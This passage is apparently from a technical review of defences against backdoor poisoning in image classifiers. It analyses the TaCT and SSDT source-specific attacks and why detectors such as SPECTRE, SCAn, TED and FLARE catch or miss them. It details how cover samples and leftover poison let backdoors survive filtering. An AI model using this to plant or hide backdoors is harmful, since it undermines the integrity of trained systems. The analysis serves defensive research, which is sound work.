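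| | Axis one | Axis two |
|---|---|---|
| Variance of clean samples | 4 | 0.04 |
| Variance with 10% poison | 4 | 0.13 |
| Divided by the variance of the whole class | 1 | 1 |
| Divided by the clean variance | 1 | 3.25 |
| Divided by the estimate from quartiles | 1 | about 2.4 |

Source-specific poisoning weakens SPECTRE less than the other two methods. SPECTRE can detect a gap between poisoned and clean images that is much smaller than the largest variation among clean images, as long as the gap lies in a direction where clean images vary little. SPECTRE could still fail under TaCT. If the network represents a stickered stop sign with the same features that distinguish one speed-limit sign from another, the gap will lie in a direction where clean images vary a lot, and rescaling won't reveal it.

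The robust estimate is also why SPECTRE needs the poisoned samples to be a minority. In the example, raising the poisoned share to 47% moves the upper quartile into the poisoned group. The quartile estimate of the variance rises to about 0.55, but the actual variance is 0.29, so axis two looks unusually narrow after rescaling.

SPECTRE's reversed result on CIFAR-100 came from a class in which about half the images were poisoned. In a more extreme case, Yang and colleagues added 1,000 images poisoned with the BadNets trigger to a class with 500 clean images from Tiny ImageNet, a 200-class photograph dataset. SPECTRE flagged 50.8% of the poisoned images and, judging by its false positive rate, almost every clean image in the class.

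### Results against TaCT

Tang and colleagues tested Activation Clustering on 1,376 GTSRB networks and 320 CIFAR-10 networks with TaCT backdoors, and on equal numbers with source-agnostic ones. They judged each class by its silhouette score. With the threshold set to catch 95% of the target classes, the false positive rate, which is the share of clean classes wrongly flagged, was zero for source-agnostic backdoors on both datasets. Under TaCT, it was 77.5% on GTSRB, or about 33 of the 42 clean classes per network, and 21.1% on CIFAR-10, or about two of nine. At 99% detection, the TaCT rates rose to 90.6% and 47.8%.

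GTSRB's uneven class sizes are unlikely to explain the increase from 0% to 77.5%. Both figures come from the same dataset with the same imbalance, so the cause must lie in the attacks. Imbalance can still weaken Activation Clustering. In *RPP*, Lin, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested it on handwritten digits with the BadNets trigger and found that its detection rate fell from 61.8% when the largest class was twice the size of the smallest to 0.1% when it was 200 times the size.

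The size test would have had a separate problem in these GTSRB networks. With 800 poisoned images and about 900 clean ones in an average target class, even a perfect split would produce groups of 47% and 53%, close to the even split expected from a clean class.

Qi and colleagues compared all three methods on CIFAR-10, using 150 poisoned samples and 150 cover samples for TaCT. They also retrained the network after each method had removed its suspects. The results are averages over three runs:

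| Method | Poisoned samples removed | Clean samples removed | Attack success after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | – | – | 96.5% |
| Spectral Signatures | 62.9% | 4.3% | 96.4% |
| Activation Clustering | 33.1% | 5.4% | 65.2% |
| SPECTRE | 100% | 0.2% | 1.7% |

The averages for Activation Clustering probably combine two very different outcomes. If it removed about 99% of the poison in one run and none in the other two, the average would be 33%. If attack success was about 3% in the first run and stayed at 96.5% in the others, the average would be about 65%. Both averages match the table. One would also expect all-or-nothing results from a method that either removes a whole group or leaves the class alone.

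The failures may have causes other than the source restriction. In the same tests, Activation Clustering removed none of the poisoned images from two source-agnostic attacks, one with a plain blended trigger and one with an invisible trigger that varied from image to image. With 150 poisoned images among 5,000 clean ones, 2-means can easily split the class by ordinary variation rather than by poisoning, whatever the attack.

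Spectral Signatures removed 225 images from each class, in total 94 poisoned images and about 2,156 clean ones. It detected most of the poisoned samples, whereas a random choice of 225 images from the target class would have included about 4% of them. The backdoor still survived, as Tang and colleagues had claimed without showing results.

The methods ranked differently in the GTSRB tests by Qi and colleagues, where Spectral Signatures removed 97.5% of the poisoned images and the other two removed none. Spectral Signatures removes images from every class, so it can't pick the wrong class, as SPECTRE may have done.

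Small classes may also have helped Spectral Signatures on GTSRB. With about 120 poisoned samples, the method would remove around 180 images from each class where possible. In a target class with only 200 clean images, removing 180 of the 320 images at random would catch about 56% of the poison on average. The 97.5% detection rate is still good, but less impressive than it would be in a larger class.

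### Why removing most of the poison can leave the backdoor intact

Spectral Signatures removed 62.9% of the poisoned samples from CIFAR-10, but about 56 remained and the attack success rate hardly changed. The rate averaged 96.4% over three runs, so it must have been at least 89% in every run.

The backdoor persists if the remaining poisoned samples are enough to teach it, as the 56 left after filtering evidently were. In the traffic-sign example, removing some of the stickered stop signs leaves fewer examples of the rule, but the rest are all still labeled "speed limit", so none of them contradict it. The cover samples don't contradict it either, since they only show that the sticker has no effect on other signs.

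The number of poisoned samples an attack needs depends on the trigger. In the same tests, Spectral Signatures removed 63.5% of the poisoned samples from the attack with the invisible, varying trigger. About 55 remained, and after retraining the attack succeeded only 1.1% of the time. TaCT used a fully opaque patch that looked the same on every image, which is probably much easier to learn from a few examples.

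Tran and colleagues reported a similar case, in which 57 of 250 poisoned images remained but attack success fell to 2.0%, compared with 1.2% for a network trained on clean data. That backdoor was already weak, succeeding only 74.2% of the time with all 250 images.

A detector's removal rate is therefore a poor guide to whether it defeats an attack, unless one also knows how many poisoned samples the attack needs. Accuracy on ordinary images doesn't help either, because it was 91.6% after retraining with each of the three methods, even though the backdoor was almost gone in one case and fully working in another.

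Relabelling could make a detector more useful when it finds only some of the poisoned samples. Chen and colleagues suggest giving the detected samples their source-class label and continuing to train the network. Training on a stickered stop sign labelled "stop" directly counters the backdoor, which deleting the image would not do. On a digit network with 33% poison, relabelling reduced the error in each class from 31–36% to at most 1.6%. It took 14 epochs, compared with 80 for retraining from scratch.

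However, their detector had found nearly all the poison and made very few mistakes. Spectral Signatures flagged about 131 clean images in the target class along with the 94 poisoned ones. Relabelling all of them would give the clean images wrong labels, and it isn't clear whether the network would end up better or worse.

### What SPECTRE gains from extra information

In the more recent tests by Yang and colleagues, SPECTRE was given the target class and the number of poisoned samples. It detected 91.8% of TaCT's poisoned samples on CIFAR-10, 85.2% on CIFAR-100 and 89.0% on Tiny ImageNet.

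If the target class is unknown, SPECTRE has to rank the classes first, and it detects none of the poison when it chooses the wrong one. If it chose the right class half the time, an expected detection rate of 91.8% would fall to about 46%. A dataset of 100 or 200 classes also has more clean classes to confuse with the target than a dataset of ten.

A defender can't tell from the ranking whether the data contains any poison. When Qi and colleagues ran SPECTRE on an unpoisoned CIFAR-10, it still removed 1.5% of the data. Spectral Signatures removed 15.0%, while Activation Clustering removed almost nothing.

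SPECTRE can also fail when the target class is known. *Backdoor Attacks Against Dataset Distillation* (2023) studies backdoors in distilled datasets, which are small synthetic training sets that stand in for large ones. It tested SPECTRE on the target class alone. SPECTRE separated poisoned samples from clean ones in some cases on SVHN, a set of house-number photographs, but could not do so on CIFAR-10, a set of object photographs. On STL10, another set of object photographs, its detection accuracy never exceeded 50%.

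The number of poisoned samples determines how many images to flag. On CIFAR-10, there were 1,000 poisoned samples, and the reported rates imply that SPECTRE flagged 1,000 images, 918 of them poisoned and about 82 clean. A defender who guessed 500 and flagged that many would have found at most half of the poisoned samples, while one who guessed 2,000 would have flagged at least 1,000 clean images, a fifth of the class.

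Qi and colleagues also based the number of removals on the true number of poisoned samples, but multiplied it by 1.5. Their 100% therefore also depended on knowing the true number. With 150 poisoned samples, SPECTRE could remove 75 clean images and still catch every poisoned one. In the tests by Yang and colleagues, each clean image it flagged meant that it missed a poisoned one. The extra removals may explain part of the difference between 91.8% and 100%.

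On all three datasets, SPECTRE detected more of TaCT's poison than its average across all the attacks that Yang and colleagues tested. Those averages were 86.0% on CIFAR-10, 65.6% on CIFAR-100 and 66.1% on Tiny ImageNet. The comparison makes TaCT look easier to detect on CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet, where its poisoned samples made up about a third of the target class or slightly less. Poisoned samples from many of the other attacks made up half the class or more, which breaks SPECTRE's assumption that poison is a minority.

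At the detection rates for TaCT, about 82 poisoned samples are missed on CIFAR-10, 37 on CIFAR-100 and 22 on Tiny ImageNet. The 82 missed on CIFAR-10 are more than the 56 that kept the backdoor working after Spectral Signatures. The networks differ, so the same number of samples may not have the same effect, but a defender who removed 91.8% of the poisoned samples on CIFAR-10 and retrained would have good reason to expect the backdoor to return.

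## Detectors that use neighbourhoods, several layers or the course of training

A poisoned sample may have unusual neighbours even if it doesn't lie in an unusual direction. A neighbourhood test finds the samples whose representations are closest to that of a given sample, and flags it as suspect if those neighbours have other labels, are far away or are few. The result depends heavily on whether the neighbours come from the training set, where some may be poisoned, or from a clean set of reference images.

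### Counting neighbours

Suppose the "speed limit" class has 900 clean images and 100 stickered stop signs, and a defender compares each image's label with the labels of its ten nearest neighbours in the whole training set. If a stickered stop sign lies among ordinary stop signs, with no other stickered ones nearby, all ten neighbours have the label "stop", and the defender detects the mismatch.

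Now suppose the poisoned images are spread evenly among the clean speed-limit signs. About nine of a poisoned image's ten nearest neighbours are then clean. All ten have the label "speed limit", and they are no further away than the neighbours of a clean image, so the test cannot distinguish the poisoned image from a clean one.

The test also fails if the poisoned images form a tight group of their own, however far that group is from the clean images. The ten nearest neighbours of each poisoned image are then also poisoned, close by and with the same label. A clean speed-limit sign photographed in fog may look more suspicious. Looking at 150 neighbours would help, because only 99 can be poisoned and the rest must come from further away. But it would also flag any clean group of fewer than 150 similar photographs. When Tang and colleagues put 800 poisoned images into a GTSRB class, a defender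 would have had to look past 799 neighbours, nearly the number of clean images in an average class.

The standard outlier detectors that Tang and colleagues tried, including one based on nearest neighbours, raised many false alarms under TaCT, possibly because poisoned and clean samples mingle in representation space. But about half of the target class was poisoned, so a test that flags rare samples would work poorly even if the two groups were far apart.

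Poisoned samples in a tight group can be each other's neighbours. Taking neighbours only from a clean reference set prevents this, but it doesn't help if the poisoned samples are mixed in with clean ones in representation space.

### Density-based clustering

A tight poisoned group is easier to find by clustering the whole class than by testing samples one at a time. Guo, Tondi and Barni (2023), in *Universal Detection of Backdoor Attacks via Density-based Clustering and Centroids Analysis*, screen training data with DBSCAN, a clustering algorithm that labels a point a core point if enough other points lie within a fixed distance of it. Core points within that distance of each other belong to the same cluster, along with any other points within that distance of them. The remaining points are outliers. Unlike 2-means, DBSCAN doesn't need the number of clusters to be set in advance, and it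 works well when clusters differ greatly in size.

DBSCAN merges two groups if a chain of core points connects them, so it can separate them only if the region between them is sparse. In the earlier toy model, with normally distributed groups of equal size, the density halfway between the centres is 47% of its peak under the source-agnostic trigger. Under the source-specific trigger, the density there is about 14% higher than at either centre, so DBSCAN would find one cluster.

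Clean classes can also split into several clusters, so Guo and colleagues add a second test. They take the average representation of a cluster, subtract the average for clean reference images of the same class, and add the difference to the representations of clean images from other classes. If the network then assigns many of those images to the class under test, the cluster is probably poisoned.

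Guo and colleagues report that the method also works on source-specific triggers. This requires the poisoned samples to form a dense region of their own, and the difference to move images from many classes even though the trigger works only on some of those classes. Neither condition is guaranteed. If the poisoned samples mix with the clean ones, the difference is close to zero and doesn't move the images.

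### Following an input through the layers

Clean and poisoned images that are mixed together at the last hidden layer may still be separate at other layers. A stop sign with a small sticker still looks like a stop sign, so its representation in the early layers should be close to those of other stop signs. If it ends up among the speed-limit signs, it must have moved there in a later layer.

Mo, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Backdoor Detection for Deep Learning via Topological Evolution Dynamics*, built a detector called TED on this idea. It screens incoming inputs and leaves the training data alone. The defender needs access to every layer and a clean reference set, which had 20 images per class for CIFAR-10. TED works as follows:

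1. Run the clean reference images through the network and store their activations at each layer.
2. Run the new input through the network and note the predicted class.
3. At each layer, sort the reference images by their distance from the input, and record the rank of the first one that belongs to the predicted class.
4. Join the ranks into a vector, and flag the input if an outlier detector, fitted to the vectors of the reference images, finds it unusual.

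Suppose the reference set has 20 images each of stop, yield and speed-limit signs, and the network has four layers. An ordinary speed-limit sign might have the ranks (2, 1, 1, 1). A stickered stop sign that the network classifies as "speed limit" might have (16, 21, 8, 1). At the second layer, all 20 stop signs are closer to it than any speed-limit sign. At the last layer, it has the same rank as the ordinary sign, so that rank alone would not distinguish them. A stickered yield sign that the network still classifies as "yield" might have (1, 3, 1, 1), and TED would not flag it.

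TED uses ranks because distances at layers of different sizes are not comparable, but ranks are fairly coarse. With 20 reference images in each of ten classes, the nearest image of the predicted class would rank about tenth on average even if distances were unrelated to class. A rank of ten at an early layer is therefore weak evidence, and TED relies on the pattern across layers.

### SSDT, a source-specific attack with varying triggers

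To test detectors that use fixed distances, Mo and colleagues introduced a source-specific attack called SSDT. Its trigger is different for each image and doesn't work on any other. The attacker controls training, and so has more power than one who can only edit the data. The attack succeeded on 98.4% of source-class images on CIFAR-10 and 99.3% on GTSRB. The network still classified 93.4% and 97.6% of triggered images from other classes correctly, so the leakage rates were at most 6.6% and 2.4%.

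The table gives the share of triggered images that each detector flagged, first for the source class and then for other classes. Mo and colleagues set the thresholds so that each detector would flag about 5% of ordinary images.

| Detector | Handwritten digits | CIFAR-10 | GTSRB |
|---|---|---|---|
| TED | 100% / 1.3% | 100% / 4.0% | 100% / 0.9% |
| Beatrix | 82.5% / 4.3% | 90.0% / 46.7% | 100% / 62.6% |
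| SCAn | 44.0% / 5.0% | 36.5% / 5.0% | 99.5% / 5.0% |
| STRIP | 0.5% / 4.0% | 0% / 7.0% | 0.5% / 4.0% |
| SentiNet | 2.8% / 4.5% | 6.8% / 5.0% | 5.3% / 5.0% |

TED did best on all three datasets. SCAn caught 99.5% of the triggered images on GTSRB, so the claim that SSDT defeats methods based on fixed distances is too strong. Beatrix, which looks at correlations between activations, also found most of the triggered images. Its score is lower mainly because it also flags triggered images from other classes. These count as false positives because the network classifies them correctly, but a defender might still want to know about them, since they show that someone is using the trigger.

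TED and SCAn detected TaCT about equally well. When set to catch 95% of triggered images, TED wrongly flagged 0.75% of clean ones on CIFAR-10 and none on GTSRB, compared with 0.47% and 0.32% for SCAn. TED has the practical advantage of evaluating each input on its own, while SCAn needs about 50 triggered images before it becomes reliable.

TED's assumption would fail if an attacker could keep triggered images close to the target class at every layer. Mo and colleagues tried three ways of training a handwritten-digit network to do this, and TED still caught every triggered image. However, digits are an easy case, and a different training method might still work.

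False alarms are a more immediate problem. At the default setting, TED rejects about 5% of ordinary inputs even if the network has no backdoor. If one input in 10,000 has a trigger, only about one alarm in 500 is real. With a stricter threshold on CIFAR-10, TED caught 92.4% of SSDT's triggered images and flagged 0.7% of the inputs to a clean network. With the same share of triggered inputs, about one alarm in 77 would be real.

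### TED-LaST: separate detectors for each class

TED fits one outlier detector to the reference images of all classes, so a vector that is ordinary for a yield sign can pass as ordinary for a speed-limit sign. Mo and colleagues' TED-LaST also screens incoming inputs, but it fits a separate detector for each predicted class.

They also weight the layers. At each layer, they link every reference image to its nearest neighbours and compute the modularity, which measures how much more often images of one class link to each other than they would by chance. For each class, they rescale the modularities so that the lowest becomes a weight of 0 and the highest a weight of 1. If three layers have modularities of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.5, their weights are 0, 0.5 and 1, and the ranks (16, 8, 1) become (0, 4, 1). This removes the highest rank, 16, and so loses information about the stickered stop sign, but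 clean images also have erratic ranks at a layer that barely separates the classes.

The tests of TED-LaST include a comparison that most studies of source-specific backdoors lack, the same attack with and without cover samples. The trigger was a small square, 1% of the data was poisoned, and there were as many cover samples as poisoned ones. The paper gives precision and F1, which combines precision with the true positive rate. The true positive rates that follow from them are:

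| Dataset and detector | Without cover samples | With cover samples |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, TED | 92% | 77% |
| CIFAR-10, TED-LaST | 97% | 96% |
| CIFAR-10, SCAn | 30% | 25% |
| CIFAR-10, STRIP | 5% | 95% |
| GTSRB, TED | 100% | 100% |
| GTSRB, TED-LaST | 100% | 100% |
| GTSRB, SCAn | 27% | 91% |
| GTSRB, STRIP | 6% | 1% |

TED-LaST clearly outperforms TED on CIFAR-10, but TED left no room for improvement on GTSRB. TED's rate dropped from 92% to 77%, which fits the idea that cover samples make triggered images look more like ordinary ones.

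Other results in the table don't fit this explanation. SCAn uses only one layer, so cover samples should hurt it most if they bring the groups together in that layer, yet on GTSRB it did far better with them. On CIFAR-10, adding cover samples raised STRIP's detection rate from almost zero to 95%. STRIP works only if the trigger survives blending with other images, so the trigger in that network seems to have been dominant, which cover samples are supposed to prevent. The paper reports attack success but not leakage for these networks, so it isn't clear that the backdoor was source-specific.

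The version without cover samples is also an unusual baseline. The attack had two source classes, each with its own target, so no rule based on the trigger alone could fit the poisoned samples, and the network had to take the source class into account even without cover samples.

TED-LaST used 200 clean images per class. For GTSRB that is 8,600 images, more than a fifth the size of the training set, and few companies that rely on an outside supplier will have that many.

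### TED++: checking that the nearest neighbour is near

A rank of 1 means that no other reference image is closer, however large the distance is. Suppose a stickered stop sign lies at a distance of 6 from the nearest speed-limit sign and at least 7 from every other reference image, while clean speed-limit signs lie within 2 of each other. TED gives the stickered sign the best possible rank, although its distance from the nearest reference image is at least three times the distance between any two clean speed-limit signs.

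*TED++* (Le, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) adds a distance limit at each layer, based on how far apart clean images of the same class are. If the nearest image of the predicted class is beyond the limit, the input gets the worst possible rank. With five reference images in each of ten classes, the stickered sign's rank would change from 1 to 50. TED++ otherwise works much like TED and also screens incoming inputs.

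Le and colleagues report AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen triggered image gets a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen clean one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. The results on source-specific attacks were:

| Attack and dataset | TED, 20 per class | TED++, 20 per class | TED, 5 per class | TED++, 5 per class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TaCT, CIFAR-10 | 0.743 | 1.000 | 0.686 | 1.000 |
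| TaCT, GTSRB | 0.933 | 0.964 | 0.844 | 0.917 |
| SSDT, CIFAR-10 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.925 | 0.998 |
| SSDT, GTSRB | 1.000 | 0.982 | 1.000 | 0.958 |

TED's score of 0.743 on TaCT is hard to reconcile with the original results. In the original tests, TED caught 95% of triggered images at a false positive rate of 0.75%, and 99% at 2%, which implies an AUROC of at least 0.98. Both evaluations used CIFAR-10 and 20 reference images per class. Le and colleagues did reproduce TED's near-perfect results on SSDT, so their implementation doesn't fail in general.

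The most obvious difference is the network, since the original test ran TaCT on the small network that Tang and colleagues had used, while Le and colleagues used ResNet-18. If the network is the cause, then in a deeper network TaCT is harder for TED to detect than SSDT, which was meant to be the worst case. Nobody seems to have tested TED on TaCT in both networks with the same code.

The test sets in *TED++* also appear to be small, since the AUROC and F1 scores for TED and TED++ are consistent with a test of 50 triggered and 50 clean images. If so, the perfect AUROC on TaCT with five reference images per class came with 5 false alarms among the 50 clean images, because the threshold was too low. A test of that size gives a standard error of about 0.05 for an AUROC near 0.74, which is too small to explain the disagreement over TED but large enough to make several of the smaller differences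 in the table unreliable.

TED++ is weaker if the reference set lacks some classes, since the target class could be one of them. In that case, it compares the input with the most probable class that has reference images. With 40% of the classes missing, its AUROC against TaCT fell from 1.00 to 0.94 on CIFAR-10 and from 0.92 to 0.80 on GTSRB.

With five reference images per class on CIFAR-10, TED++ scored 0.996 and 0.931 on the two attacks that Qi and colleagues designed to remove latent separability. Le and colleagues take their results as evidence against Qi and colleagues' conclusion that an attack can do this, but the two findings are compatible. Qi and colleagues tested mostly detectors that use the last hidden layer, and an attack can mix poisoned and clean samples at that layer while leaving them apart at earlier ones.

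### FLARE: searching several layers of the training data

Unlike the TED family, which needs clean reference images and doesn't clean the training set, FLARE screens training data without needing clean images. The method described in *FLARE* first puts the feature maps from every hidden layer on a common scale. It then takes an unusually large or small value from each map, joins these values into one long vector per image and reduces the number of dimensions.

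FLARE then looks for a subspace in which clean images from different classes lie close together by leaving out features from the last few layers, which mostly encode the class. It divides the whole dataset into two clusters, rather than clustering each class separately, and treats the more stable cluster as poisoned. A cluster is stable if it holds together over a wide range of density thresholds, as one would expect of images with the same trigger.

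In tests by Yang and colleagues, FLARE detected 88.1% of TaCT's poisoned samples on CIFAR-10 but none on CIFAR-100 or Tiny ImageNet. Its false positive rates help explain both results.

On CIFAR-10, FLARE's false positive rate of 2.73% corresponds to about 1,340 images. The training set contained 1,500 cover samples, and if FLARE flagged them at the same 88.1% rate as poisoned samples, they would account for about 1,320 of these. Its false positives may therefore have been almost entirely cover samples. This would be consistent with FLARE's removal of class features, since cover and poisoned samples both carry the trigger. It would also mean that the trigger had a common effect on the representations of images with different labels, regardless of what happened at the last layer. FLARE still missed about 119 poisoned samples, more than the roughly 56 that kept the backdoor working after Spectral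 Signatures.

On Tiny ImageNet, the false positive rate of 0.50% corresponds to about 499 clean images. Each class has 500, so FLARE probably mistook an ordinary class for the poison. It had the same false positive rate, and detected only 0.1% of the poison, when the attack was source-agnostic with a blended trigger. On CIFAR-10 it also missed 93% of the samples poisoned with the ordinary BadNets patch. The zeros for TaCT can therefore be explained by FLARE choosing the wrong cluster, even if the poisoned samples are separate from clean ones at some layers. This mistake is more likely when the poisoned group is small, as it was for TaCT on CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet.

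### Watching the network learn

Some methods screen training data by how quickly the network learns each sample. They assume that a trigger is easier to learn than ordinary features, so the loss on poisoned samples falls first. *FLARE* tested this assumption by tracking a ResNet-18 network on CIFAR-10 over its first ten epochs. The attack success rate rose quickly to nearly 100% with a single target class and a source-agnostic trigger, but stayed below the accuracy on clean images in all-to-all attacks, where the target depends on the image's class.

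These tests didn't include source-specific attacks. Like an all-to-all backdoor, a source-specific one requires the network to recognise both the trigger and the class, which suggests that it would also develop late.

Poisoned samples may be separate from clean ones early in training and mingle with them later. In the GTSRB attacks by Tang and colleagues, 800 of the 1,200 triggered training images had the target label. Before the network can tell signs apart, predicting "speed limit" for every stickered image is right two-thirds of the time, so the network may learn this shortcut first and correct it later, as it learns to fit the cover samples. Measuring the success and leakage rates after each epoch would show whether this happens. If it does, a defender should save the representations from the early epochs as well as the final ones.

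Confusion Training detects poisoned images by interfering with learning. The defender adds known clean images with wrong labels that keep changing during training. This makes ordinary images hard to fit, but the network can still fit poisoned ones, so the defender treats any image the network fits as suspect. Yang and colleagues tested the method with 30 clean images per class. It found 82.7% of TaCT's poisoned samples on CIFAR-10, 95.2% on CIFAR-100 and 99.5% on Tiny ImageNet, with false positive rates of 5.0%, 1.5% and 1.6% respectively.

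These results are much better than FLARE's on CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet, and they show that a source-specific backdoor can survive training that disrupts ordinary classification. However, Confusion Training is inconsistent, and on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 it found none of the samples from BPP, an attack that slightly reduces the number of colours in an image as its trigger. BPP is not source-specific, so the method's success seems to depend more on the form of the trigger than on which classes the trigger affects.

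## Detectors that use information from outside the class

Even when poisoned and clean samples form a single hump, the poisoned class can be more spread out than a clean one. In the ten-class toy model, its variance is about 60% higher. With 1,700 images, roughly the size of a poisoned GTSRB class, the standard error of a variance is about 3.4%, so a defender who knew the clean variance would easily notice the excess. A defender who looks only at the speed-limit class doesn't know the clean variance, and so can't tell whether the spread comes from poisoning or from normal variation among speed-limit signs. Other classes and clean reference images can provide a baseline.

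### SCAn: borrowing the spread of other classes

Tang and colleagues built SCAn (statistical contamination analyzer) on their model of a representation as a class centre, or identity, plus some variation. They assume that the variation has the same distribution in every class. Their example is a smile, which changes different people's faces in much the same way. If the assumption holds, a defender can learn from other people's photographs how much one person's photographs should vary.

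SCAn treats both parts as normally distributed. The covariance $S_\mu$ describes how the class identities differ from each other, and $S_\varepsilon$ describes how images within a class vary. The defender estimates both from clean images by expectation-maximisation, which repeats two steps until the estimates settle:

1. Given the current covariances, estimate each class's identity and treat the rest of each representation as variation.
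2. Recompute the two covariances from those estimates.

In one dimension, with $m$ images in a class, the formula for the identity reduces to

$$\hat\mu = \frac{m\,s_\mu}{m\,s_\mu + s_\varepsilon}\,\bar r,$$

where $s_\mu$ and $s_\varepsilon$ are the two variances. This is the class average, pulled towards the centre of all the classes. If the variances are equal, one image gives half its own value and 30 images give 97% of their average, so the correction matters only for very small classes.

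SCAn then splits every class in the training data into two groups. It starts from a random split, then repeatedly computes each group's centre and moves each image to the group with the nearer centre. This is the 2-means algorithm that Activation Clustering uses, except that SCAn makes the small correction above and measures distances in units of ordinary variation.

SCAn estimates clean variation from clean images of all classes, so its estimate, unlike SPECTRE's, doesn't depend on how much of the target class is poison. This matters for the original TaCT experiments on GTSRB, where poison made up nearly half of an average target class.

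Finally, SCAn measures how much better two groups describe the class than one:

$$J_t = \sum_{r}\Big[(r-\mu_t)^\top S_\varepsilon^{-1}(r-\mu_t) - (r-\mu_{j})^\top S_\varepsilon^{-1}(r-\mu_{j})\Big].$$

Here $\mu_t$ is the centre of the whole class and $\mu_j$ is the centre of the group that contains $r$. $J_t$ is twice the logarithm of a likelihood ratio, the probability of the data under two normal distributions divided by its probability under one.

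### A clean class also has a large J

The earlier calculation for 2-means carries over to $J$. If a class has $n$ images along one dimension, in groups with shares $p$ and $1-p$ whose centres are $d$ standard deviations apart, then

$$J = n\,p(1-p)\,d^2.$$

With 100 images, 20% of them poisoned, and a gap of 4 standard deviations, $J = 100 \times 0.16 \times 16 = 256$.

Splitting a clean class of 100 normally distributed images at its mean gives $J \approx 64$, again 0.64 per image. The class contains only one group, but two centres always fit better than one when the algorithm chooses the split.

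Tang and colleagues bring in Wilks' theorem, according to which $J$ should follow a chi-squared distribution. That would be fine for a split chosen in advance, where $J$ would average 1 in this example. It doesn't hold for a split that the algorithm picks to fit the data. The mistake turns out to be fairly harmless, because SCAn goes on to compare the classes with each other:

$$J^*_t = \frac{|J_t - \text{median}(J)|}{1.4826 \times \text{MAD}(J)}.$$

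MAD, the median absolute deviation, is the median distance of the classes' values from their median. The factor 1.4826 makes it comparable to a standard deviation. Tang and colleagues standardise $J$ with the chi-squared degrees of freedom before this step, but this doesn't change $J^*$ if every class has the same degrees of freedom.

For example, suppose nine clean classes have $J$ values of 50, 54, 57, 61, 63, 65, 68, 73 and 79, and the target class has 256. The median is 64 and the MAD is 8, so the target class scores $192/11.9 \approx 16$. The highest score among the clean classes is 1.3. SCAn flags classes that score above $e^2 \approx 7.39$.

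Tang and colleagues state that a class above this threshold is contaminated with a confidence greater than $1 - 10^{-9}$. That figure assumes that the values for clean classes follow a normal distribution far into its tail and that ten or 43 classes are enough to estimate its width, and neither assumption is safe. The formula also takes the absolute value of the difference, so it can flag a class for being unusually uniform.

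A comparison with the median works only while most classes are clean. Tang and colleagues planted several backdoors at once, each with its own trigger and target. With 1% of the training data as the clean set, SCAn began to miss targets when there were eight triggers. On GTSRB, it could handle 21 target classes out of 43 with a clean set of 18% of the data. An attacker who targets more than half of the classes defeats the comparison but damages the network. On a set of 1,001 object classes, accuracy fell from 76.3% to 71.1% and attack success from 99.3% to 58.4%.

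### When classes don't vary alike

If a clean class of 100 images varies twice as much as the average class, each squared distance is four times as large. Splitting it at the mean then gives $J \approx 4 \times 64 \approx 255$, almost exactly the value for the poisoned class above. SCAn can't distinguish a class with an extra population from a more varied class because it assumes that all classes vary equally.

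Tang and colleagues noticed a mild case of this on MegaFace, a face dataset. Classes that contained both baby and adult photographs of the same person had higher values of $J^*$ than other clean classes, though still well below those of poisoned classes. The baby and adult photographs form two groups, which can raise $J^*$ even though neither group is poisoned.

The assumption seems most reasonable for faces and traffic signs, where lighting and angle affect every class similarly. It is harder to defend for general objects, because some variation, such as a cat curling up, has no equivalent in classes like trucks. Even so, SCAn gave the target class by far the highest score on the 1,001 object classes. So the method can work even when the assumption is false, provided the differences in how clean classes vary are small compared with the effect of the poison. Most of the evidence for shared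 variation is indirect in this way. Estimating $S_\varepsilon$ separately for each clean class and comparing the results would test the assumption directly.

$J$ also grows with class size because its published formula is a sum over images. A clean class of 1,000 images should have a $J$ ten times that of a clean class of 100. If a dataset's median class has 900 images and half the classes are within 400 images of that, the clean classes in the one-dimensional example have a median $J$ of about 573 and a MAD of about 255.

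Adding 800 poisoned images to a class of 900, at a distance of 4 standard deviations, gives $J \approx 6{,}776$ and $J^* \approx 16$. Adding 120 at the same distance gives $J \approx 1{,}694$ and $J^* \approx 3$, which is below the threshold. The two GTSRB experiments that disagreed about SCAn used close to these numbers of poisoned images. Uneven class sizes could therefore explain both results, even if the poison mixed equally well with the clean images in both. But an implementation that divided $J$ by the number of images would largely avoid the problem, so this explanation depends on the code each group ran.

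### Conflicting results on TaCT

SCAn was close to perfect in the original offline tests, where it judges each class from all of its images together. With the threshold set to catch 99.5% of target classes, it wrongly flagged 0.19% of clean classes on GTSRB and none on CIFAR-10. Each GTSRB network has 42 clean classes, so about one network in twelve would have a false alarm. When SCAn judged single images online at the same detection rate, it wrongly flagged 1.82% of clean images on GTSRB and 0.75% on CIFAR-10.

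Qi and colleagues found that SCAn removed all of TaCT's poisoned samples on CIFAR-10 and that attack success after retraining was 0.5%. SCAn also removed 4.9% of the clean images, about 2,450, while SPECTRE removed only 0.2%. If most of those 2,450 were in the target class, SCAn had split that class of 5,000 roughly in half and removed the half that contained all the poison.

The formula for $J$ shows how this could happen. As with Activation Clustering, SCAn finds the correct split here only if the gap exceeds about 4.7 standard deviations. If the gap is smaller, it could choose the right class and still split it in the wrong place. A compact poisoned group would then fall entirely on one side of the cut.

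In Yang and colleagues' tests, by contrast, SCAn missed TaCT's target class on all three datasets. Too little poison can't explain the miss on CIFAR-10, because they used as many poisoned images there as Tang and colleagues and almost seven times as many as Qi and colleagues.

One possible cause is a shortage of clean images. With 30 per class, SCAn had only 300 clean images on CIFAR-10, while a ResNet-18 representation has 512 dimensions. A covariance matrix estimated from 300 images in ten classes captures variation in at most 290 directions, so it has no inverse, and the software must substitute something for $S_\varepsilon^{-1}$. Tang and colleagues had 1,000 clean images for 512 dimensions, which is enough for an inverse.

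Other results don't fit this explanation well. The same 30 clean images per class come to 3,000 images on CIFAR-100 and 6,000 on Tiny ImageNet, and SCAn missed TaCT on both datasets too. It also detected five other attacks on CIFAR-10 with the same 300 clean images. Tang and colleagues report that SCAn still worked when the clean set was 0.3% of the training data, which on GTSRB would be about 118 images. It also worked when up to 17% of the supposedly clean images in each class were poisoned.

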